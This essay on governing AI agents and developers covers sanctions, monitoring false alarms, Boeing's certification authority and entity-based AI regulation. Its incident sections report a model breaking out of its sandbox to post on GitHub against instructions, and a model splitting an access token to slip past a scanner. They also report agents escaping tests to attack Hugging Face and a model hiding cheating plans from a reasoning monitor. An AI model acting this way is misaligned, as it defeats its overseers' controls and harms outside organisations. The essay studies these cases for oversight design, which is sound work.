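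The best protection is to keep the holder's own record separate from the role and give that record more weight as it grows. Staff should also be able to question the agent's payment decisions without accusing it of anything. A clerk who notices an odd payment may assume that the agent would not hold the role if it made such mistakes, so the city could require the clerk to query a few payments every week, including some that look normal.

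## Withdrawing and restoring trust

Suppose a clerk queries an odd payment, and it turns out the agent paid a builder €900 for work that nobody did. The city now has four options for what to let the agent do next.

| Response | What changes | When it fits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The supplier repairs the fault while the agent keeps working | The harm is small and the cause is clear | The repair passes a rerun of old cases |
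| Restrict | The city lowers the cap, or a clerk approves some payments | The fault affects one kind of work | Enough clean, checked payments |
| Suspend | The agent stops paying, but the supplier keeps its contract | The cause is unknown and the next error could be large | An investigation |
| Remove | The city ends the contract | The supplier stole, lied or can't repair the fault | A new application, if the city allows one |

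The city should agree on these responses with its suppliers in advance. Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly stop trusting automation after an error they didn't expect. Without a plan, the city could remove a good agent from its role over one embarrassing payment, yet leave a more expensive but familiar fault unpunished.

### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones usually had graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules might settle for cash and sake. The village could also seize the offender's tools and horses until he paid a fine, and in the worst cases it could banish him. Ostrom argued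 that a small penalty is enough to remind a person who slipped to follow the rules, and that it shows everyone else that someone is watching. A heavy fine on a person in an emergency may only make them resentful.

Moderate penalties also make whitewashing less attractive. A supplier that stays and accepts a penalty keeps the value of its business, *V*, minus the penalty. If it leaves and returns under a new name, it gets *d·r·V* and loses its deposit, *S*, provided the contract says that leaving to escape a penalty forfeits the deposit. It therefore stays if

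*penalty ≤ (1 − d·r)·V + S*.

This is the same limit as in the honesty condition. The supplier in the earlier example, which could easily return under a new name, would therefore accept a penalty of up to €290 without a deposit, or up to €1,290 with a €1,000 deposit (illustrative figures). If the city asks for more, the supplier is better off disappearing.

A scheme that always starts with a warning lets every supplier offend once without penalty. That is tolerable for a late payment but not for theft, so a serious offence should bring a serious sanction the first time. AI agents can also repeat a mistake much faster than villagers can. If an update makes an agent misread forty invoices in a day, the city should count the misreadings as one failure because they share a cause, but it shouldn't wait for the fortieth before restricting the agent.

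The city should penalize suppliers less for errors they report themselves than for errors the auditors discover. Otherwise suppliers would have a reason to hide their errors.

### One agent or every copy

The sanction should apply to every agent that shares the cause of the failure. If a supplier's outdated vendor list caused the €900 error, the city can restrict only that supplier's agent. If the error came from a model that all three suppliers use, restricting one agent leaves the same fault in the other two. Stopping a single running copy achieves even less, because the supplier can start another.

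Suspending all three agents would leave clerks about 132 invoices a day to pay, which is 22 hours of work at ten minutes each (illustrative). A city without spare clerks would feel pressure to keep a faulty agent running, so it should arrange a substitute before it needs one. The substitute might be a fourth supplier's agent that runs on a different model, with clerks paying only the urgent invoices until that agent starts.

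### Automatic suspension and false alarms

Hu and colleagues mention that Uber drivers may lose access to the platform when their rating falls below a threshold. The advantage of an automatic rule is speed. An agent that settles 44 invoices a day would make 440 payments while the city waited ten days for a hearing.

But when serious misconduct is rare, most alarms are false. Let *b* be the share of months in which an agent commits serious misconduct, *t* the share of those months that a monitor flags, and *f* the share of honest months that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is real is

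*b·t ÷ [b·t + (1 − b)·f]*.

Suppose many cities together observe 10,000 agent-months, with misconduct in one of every 500. The monitor catches 95% of the bad months and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (all figures are illustrative). It flags 19 of the 20 bad months and about 200 of the 9,980 honest ones. Only 19 of the roughly 219 alarms, or about 9%, are real, even though the monitor seems accurate. To make half the alarms real, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

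A brief pause may still be worthwhile. If a dishonest agent could steal €6,000 in a day, pausing it after an alarm saves about €520 on average. If the pause costs €300 in late fees and clerks' time, the city should pause the agent. Removing the supplier on the same evidence would be a mistake, because more than nine times in ten the supplier would be honest.

An automatic rule should impose only short, reversible sanctions, such as a pause. During the pause, an auditor can look for evidence that the monitor didn't use, for example by phoning the vendors. If the auditor's check is independent of the monitor and equally accurate, about 82% of the alarms the auditor confirms are real. Rereading the same data would add much less.

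Rivals can also abuse automatic suspension. On some blockchains, a false rating costs less than a cent, so if bad ratings alone triggered a suspension, a competitor could get a supplier suspended very cheaply. The city should suspend suppliers automatically only on evidence from its own logs.

A longer suspension needs a hearing. The supplier should see which payments are in question and have a chance to explain them. Someone other than the person who raised the concern should decide by a fixed date. Without a deadline, even a temporary suspension could ruin a small supplier before anyone has found it at fault.

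### How long a failure should count

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit bureaus must generally remove late payments from a person's report after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. These limits don't apply when the stakes are higher, as when the person seeks a loan of at least $150,000 or a job that pays at least $75,000 a year.

Such rules throw away useful information. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studied people whose bankruptcies had dropped off their credit reports. Their credit scores jumped, and banks gave them more cards with higher total limits. In the longer run, they fell behind on payments more often than their full records would have predicted. The rule had made them look safer than they were, which hurt lenders and perhaps the borrowers too.

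The arguments for forgetting are about fairness and incentives. A person may have changed a good deal in ten years, and someone whose record can never improve has little reason to try. In Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi's model (*Bankruptcy*, 2015), forgetting weakens a borrower's incentive to avoid a first default but gives those who have already defaulted a reason to make an effort again. Under some conditions, the second effect is large enough to justify forgetting.

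Research on crime suggests a less arbitrary way to set a time limit. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980. Those arrested for robbery at 18 were no more likely to be arrested than other people their age once they had gone about 7.7 years without another arrest. For burglary, it took about 3.8 years. A city with enough data could keep each kind of failure on the record until it no longer helped to predict another.

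The penalty may have to end sooner than that. Suppose a mark on the record halves a supplier's monthly profit from €100 to €50. With the earlier figures, six months of reduced profit costs the supplier €265 in today's money, and seven months costs €302. The supplier with no deposit would leave rather than lose more than €290, so the mark can reduce its profit for at most six months. With a €1,000 deposit, the limit rises to €1,290, so even a permanent mark, which costs €1,000, wouldn't drive it away. After the penalty ends, the city can still keep the failure in its own files to help predict errors.

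A fault in an agent's configuration should stay on the record until the supplier shows that it has removed the cause, because software faults don't go away on their own. Removing a failure from the record after a set time makes sense for the supplier's own failures, such as careless supervision, because its staff and habits can change.

The supplier's behaviour should also affect when the clock starts. In the United States, the clock for a debt that goes to collection starts at about the time the borrower first fell behind, so a collector can't restart it by buying the debt. The city could start the clock on the date of the failure if the supplier reported it promptly, and on the date of discovery if the supplier hid it.

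### Can a sanction deter or reform an AI agent?

Reputation loses much of its force if sanctions don't affect the agent, as Hu and colleagues argue in their wider case against reputation for AI agents. They go through four justifications for punishment set out by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and conclude that none of them works:

- Deterrence requires a lasting expectation of punishment, but an agent with fixed weights carries no such expectation from one session to the next.
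- Retribution requires someone who can suffer.
- Incapacitation fails because an operator can replace a deleted agent with an identical copy in seconds.
- Rehabilitation requires moral growth through experience, whereas retraining is a technical process that the operator carries out.

In a hypothetical "virtual jail", the operator writes into the agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse and promise to improve, but the lesson disappears when the context is cleared. In a survey of 3,559 people, respondents wanted to punish AI systems while recognising that punishment would neither deter the systems nor give them what they deserved.

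The argument about retribution matters little to a city that wants its invoices paid correctly. The argument about deterrence is strong but incomplete, because an agent doesn't need to remember a warning that its operator repeats at the start of every session. But in experiments by Jung and colleagues, telling models that future partners would see their choices made them only slightly more cooperative. The city can measure the effect on its own agents by running the same tempting invoices with and without a warning. An effect as small as the one in those experiments would not justify a higher cap.

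Hu and colleagues are least convincing on incapacitation, because the city controls access to its payment system and can refuse a configuration however many copies exist. The operator could disguise the configuration with a trivial change, so the city needs a way to verify what is running, but the configuration binding that Hu and colleagues recommend would provide one.

The disagreement about rehabilitation is partly about words. The city needs the agent to behave differently, whether or not it feels remorse. In practice, retraining may change what the agent reveals but not what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong penalties, the model learned to leave the plan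 out of its reasoning and kept cheating. A supplier that retrains its agent until the city's monitor stops raising alarms could produce the same result, so the city should test the retrained agent with a method that the supplier didn't train against.

Sanctioning the operator avoids most of these problems, as long as there is an operator to sanction. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for businesses that AI systems run with little human control. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation" and AI agents would run it, and the company could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Fines would take money it needs for computing power, so companies that kept breaking the rules would shrink or close. Hu and colleagues object that this changes who is liable without making the agent itself accountable. That may be enough for the city, since fines can put a company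 out of business even if they don't deter its software. But a company with few assets might go bankrupt before it had compensated anyone, so the city would still want a deposit.

### What restoration requires

A firm that has lost a power can show that it has changed by using part of that power under supervision. The supervised work must be able to reveal the old problem. If a supplier lost its role for favouring its sister company, six months of invoices from other vendors would not show whether it had stopped.

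An AI agent can regain its role by passing tests, provided that the supplier has changed its configuration. Suppose the old agent obeyed hidden instructions in 2% of forged invoices. By the rule of three, the new version must resist about 150 independent forgeries in a row to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 2%. Someone other than the supplier should write most of the forgeries, because a supplier can easily make an agent resist the ones that fooled it before. The city should also rerun ordinary invoices, since an agent that now holds every payment would pass the forgery test.

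Passing the tests restores trust only in the agent. A supplier that concealed the fault has to earn back its own reputation by reporting later problems promptly.

### Boeing's authority to certify its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets a unit inside Boeing act on its behalf in issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that new planes are safe to operate. In November 2019, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, the FAA took this power back for all new MAX planes.

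Fortune (2019) reports that the FAA cited an unprecedented number of finished planes awaiting delivery, which it hadn't considered when it delegated the power. According to AIN (2019), the agency said it had enough inspectors to do the work itself and set conditions in its letter for giving the power back. Boeing would need working quality control, stable delivery processes, and design and production processes that met all the standards. In 2022 the FAA also took over issuing certificates for the 787 because of production problems. Shepardson and Johnson (2022) report that it would keep issuing them until it was confident that Boeing consistently built 787s to the approved design. These conditions specified what Boeing had to fix, but the FAA would still judge how much improvement was enough.

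FAA control of the final certificate did not prevent the next failure. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The four bolts meant to hold it were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane in October 2023 (Michigan Public, 2025). Boeing had no power to issue MAX certificates at that time, so the plane's certificate would have come from the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the blowout. Its *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* traces the problem to an earlier stage, when workers did not properly document their work on the plug, so nobody inspected it after they closed it.

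The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It raised this exposure cap to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The NTSB also urged the FAA to direct its audits at past problems and systemic issues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Boeing regained the power to issue certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 planes, with the two alternating weeks. This freed FAA inspectors to watch critical assembly work and to check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that, over eight months of data, production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It let Boeing certify all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July, while continuing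 its own inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks were a good way to test Boeing. The factories and models were the same in both sets of weeks, so a large difference in findings would have suggested that Boeing's unit was too lenient. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. Rare defects would also be hard to detect this way. At 42 planes a month, Boeing would build 336 MAX planes in eight months and might certify half of them. Even if none of those 168 had a serious defect, the rule of three would only put the rate of serious defects below about 1.8%. The decision is easier to defend as a better use of inspectors, since the missing bolts showed how much a check at the end of production can miss.

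The FAA also did not automatically extend its confidence to Boeing's new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agency had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from the new line.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

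Boeing had to satisfy an outside regulator, but OpenAI itself made the equivalent decision about its own model, which it had trained to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process. OpenAI had given some staff access to the model and was monitoring its use when two kinds of problem appeared that the company's tests had missed.

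In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, an internal chat system, but the contest's rules were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

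In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step.

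OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, as of 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

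This is roughly the right sequence for restoring an AI agent's role, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI gave no counts and described no outside review. It acknowledged that the model may not misbehave in the same way each time, so a replay without misbehavior doesn't prove that the safeguards would have worked. The replayed situations may also have resembled the incidents behind the new tests, which would make them easier to pass than unfamiliar situations.

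The severity ratings are also worth re-examining. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The city would record this as a near miss and rate its severity by the damage the command could have done.

OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. People are more likely to take alarms seriously when fewer are false, but each adjustment could also let through something the earlier version would have caught, so the replay should be run again after each one. Letting the user decide whether a paused session continues is also risky, because the user is waiting for the result. If an invoice agent set off an alarm, the city should let an auditor decide whether it continues, rather than the clerk whose payments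 were late.

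## Judging AI developers by their record

OpenAI decided for itself when its long-running model was safe to use again. A regulator checking that decision could test the model, but it would also need to know who at OpenAI could order a pause, which systems the monitors covered, and what happened to employees who raised concerns. Because the answers describe the company, most will still be useful after OpenAI replaces the model.

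Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may release several models in a year and alter each one after release. Their managers, procedures and incentives usually change more slowly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the finished model before release could not have caught this, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

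### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, whatever models they are training. Other proposals have used a feature of the model to decide whom a law covers. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

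In the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which improved its answers by reasoning at length first, and a smaller model called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Measuring the computing that goes into training is also hard. It is unclear whether the total should include generating artificial training data or a training run that failed halfway. It is also unclear whether the law covers a smaller, better model that a covered model helped to design. Each question has several reasonable answers, so a developer could choose the ones that keep it just below the legal threshold. A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

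Some failures by AI developers have little to do with any model's features. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a risky launch.

Laws that regulate how AI is used have a different weakness. Texas's House Bill 1709, considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and most business users of AI systems that affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a firm might have had to write these documents just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Yet such a law would do little about a model that had learned in training to deceive its users, because they could hardly discover this.

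Some writers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can quickly make a safe product risky by running its business badly. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer monitoring it continuously.

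Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A regulator could examine how each firm trains, tests, stores and deploys its models, and how it guards its secrets and screens its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties for developers without choosing among them. Under light regulation, a developer would report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and how it had looked for them. It would also report risky decisions between these reports, so nobody would have to settle whether a change counted as a "new model". A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest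 decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection.

There is still a case for regulating models, since a model can be dangerous whoever owns it. Under Hadfield's proposed register, a regulator could suspend one model's registration without judging the company, for example after another developer reported a dangerous capability that nobody else had tested for. Rules on how models are used also have a place, because a hospital knows more than a developer about how its doctors rely on a model's diagnosis.

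Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that both kinds of rule have some role. They concede that their approach would miss small firms if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, and say they have no very good answer. They worry less about large firms that split their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover only developers that have both trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that built a frontier model with less computing would not be covered until the regulator lowered the computing threshold.

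None of these triggers depends on how well a company has behaved. A regulator could supervise every large developer equally strictly, or it could go further and give those with better records more freedom. An American regulator has tried the second approach with another kind of software.

### The FDA's attempt to precertify firms

In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, for software that works as a medical device. The FDA normally reviews such products one at a time before they go on sale, which suits a scanner better than an app whose maker keeps updating it. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to replace episodic oversight with more continuous oversight that draws on what the agency learns about the organisation making the software.

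Under the plan, the FDA would first assess the firm. It would then decide whether each product needed a review before sale, and shorten the review for those that did, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) explains. In return, the firm would keep supplying data on how its products performed in use.

The appraisals covered twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, testing and control of outside contractors. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), the agency identified 250 indicators and metrics. It sorted the common ones into nine groups: complaints, data quality, defects, user activity, regression testing (checks that an update hasn't broken anything), releases, rollbacks, services and security.

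The FDA learned more from these measurements than from the firms' written procedures alone. It also noticed that the firms differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their procedures. Others could also say which measurements they used to keep devices safe, and the most mature could give examples of improving a device because of a measurement.

Nine firms took part, including Apple, Samsung and the startup Pear Therapeutics. The number stayed below ten largely because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties for the same information.

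Every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review, and the FDA planned to compare the results with mock reviews based on the appraisals. For new products, it could use only the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and few products qualified. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from firms outside the pilot. *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* (McCarty, 2022) identifies this inability to confine the results to participants as a central flaw. The FDA also couldn't require participants to supply extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

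In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot. It concluded that the scheme was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would require legislation. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's device compliance office, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for a second attempt with more support from Congress.

But new legislation would not solve all the problems. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a firm had passed or with a detailed report, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. The FDA also found that appraising a firm could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk devices could skip individual review.

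The pilot was also based on the assumption that good processes lead to safe devices, and it had too few devices to test this seriously. Companies do not always outlast their products' problems. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

### What a developer's record can contain

A regulator of AI developers could avoid the FDA's first mistake by deciding in advance what to measure. Four kinds of evidence seem most useful.

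| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept, revised or broken | Whether the company accepts the costs it promised to accept | Vague promises are easy to keep |
| Incidents, with the dates of discovery and disclosure | How well the company contains and monitors its models, and how open it is | A company that looks harder finds more |
| Forecasts compared with outcomes | Whether the company understands its own models | It may forecast only what is easy to predict |
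| Audit findings and repairs | Whether its procedures work in practice | It may have chosen the auditor or the questions |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on their promises about safety, security and openness. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so the scores partly measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get the same zero as one that left them exposed.

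A company can also revise a promise before it has been tested. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this condition, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the new policy exempts the situation in which the old promise would have mattered most, when rivals are close and stopping would hurt the company.

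When a company revises a voluntary promise, a fair record would contain both versions, the date and the company's reasons. An open revision is much better than a secret breach, but the regulator should still put less weight on the company's next voluntary promise. ARI would reduce reliance on such promises by holding every covered developer to a federal minimum, and the level of safety protected by that minimum could not fall from one review to the next.

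Forecasts are easier to score. Suppose a developer states, before each release, how likely its safeguards are to survive a month of outside attacks. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

*(forecast − outcome)²*,

where the outcome is 1 if the safeguards survive and 0 if they fail. Lower scores are better. A developer that says 90% ten times and is right nine times scores 0.09. Another that says 99% ten times and is right seven times scores about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time (all figures are illustrative). The second developer may be no less honest than the first, but a regulator should be slower to accept its assurances. The regulator should also choose the questions, so that the developer can't improve its score with easy ones.

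### Incidents and the price of candour

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims.

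The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI describes the attack as a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls, isolating its test environments better and spending more on monitoring. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), a spokesperson adds that OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. The spokesperson also objects that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified.

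In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anthropic blamed a faulty test setup. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped document the Hugging Face attack and was also investigating Anthropic's incidents.

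Late disclosure seems to be common. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms have often revealed AI breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A developer's record should separate the time from incident to discovery, which reflects the quality of its monitoring, from the time from discovery to disclosure, which reflects its openness. Otherwise, a company that took three months to notice an escape and reported it the next day would look much the same as one that noticed at once and waited three months to report it.

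Judging developers by the number of incidents they report can make the more candid company look worse. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes in a year. The first detects 80 and reports them all, while the second detects 10 and reports 5. The second then looks sixteen times safer to the public. If the first company's report also leads to a lawsuit, its competitors may decide not to count their own escapes.

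A regulator can estimate how much is missing if outsiders search for incidents too. Let the company's log contain *a* incidents, let outside researchers find *b*, and let *m* appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the company has found about *m ÷ b* of all incidents, so the total is roughly

*a × b ÷ m*.

Suppose a company's log lists 40 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The log contains half of the incidents that outsiders found, so if it contains half of all incidents, the total is about 80 and the company has missed about 40. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the conspicuous incidents and miss the subtle ones. A regulator could also stage harmless escapes and count how many the company notices and reports.

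It isn't clear that OpenAI was punished for being candid. It gave the state a total, but the attorney general alleges that it refused to provide details of the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency when unsure whether an incident mattered. The regulator can now compare later disclosures with that promise. Companies that report incidents promptly should get a lighter penalty, as the city's suppliers do.

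### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this evidence comes from the developer, so someone else has to check it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Several large developers then agreed to outside audits or evaluations in a voluntary White House accord.

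Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), it said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for evaluators' access or reporting, or a settled system of funding. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer.

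The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic said on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

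Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary more than two months after the review ended, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal independently what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness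 that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, so they go on the company's record only as claimed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
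- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training.

This gives outsiders unusual access to material such as source code, unfinished models and training data, but it still seems to fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors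 can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. He grants that OpenAI may have met the weaker commitment in the White House accord. A regulator keeping a record would list the two commitments separately, with the accord's as plausibly kept and Altman's pledge as so far unmet.

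The limits on conversations matter because employees often know where a company's records are incomplete. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator who hears only from employees confident enough to volunteer will get a biased picture.

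### Who checks the evaluators

In both companies' programmes, the developer chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access. The developer can also shape the result by setting the questions. To limit this, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and publish the results. This would make it harder to present a vague assurance as a finding, but it would not cover dangers about which the developer has made no claim.

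ARI would put the government in charge of judging whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help with the first judgement, but the government would always make the second. ARI sees no healthy market of private auditors yet, so government examiners would make both judgements at first, with a standing team for developers modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

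If enough accredited auditors emerged, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would examine the developer as well. Later the government would assign a second private auditor in place of most of its own examinations, but it would keep doing some in every field to preserve its expertise and give auditors a track record. Suppose the government repeats 20 examinations by each of two auditors and finds that the first missed serious faults in 5 and the second in only 1. The samples are small, but they would justify a closer look at the first auditor's other work.

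A public register can help collect such evidence. Under California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, AI auditors enrol in a state agency's register, and people can report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to the agency. Enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The register becomes useful if someone investigates the reports and a banned auditor can't enrol again under a new company name.

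### How much freedom a good record should buy

With five to ten frontier developers in the country, a regulator has very few cases from which to learn which practices prevent disasters, so a clean record on catastrophes proves almost nothing. The regulator can learn more from frequent, minor failures, such as unanswered alerts or late repairs. This assumes that companies that handle small problems well also prevent large ones, and the FDA left a similar premise largely untested.

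Rewards for a good record could also protect incumbents. Regulating only developers that spend above a high threshold spares startups the cost of regulation, but if a long record earned faster approval, a newcomer would wait longer than established companies however good its work was. The regulator can reduce the incumbents' advantage by rewarding practices that a newcomer can demonstrate within weeks, such as detecting staged escapes.

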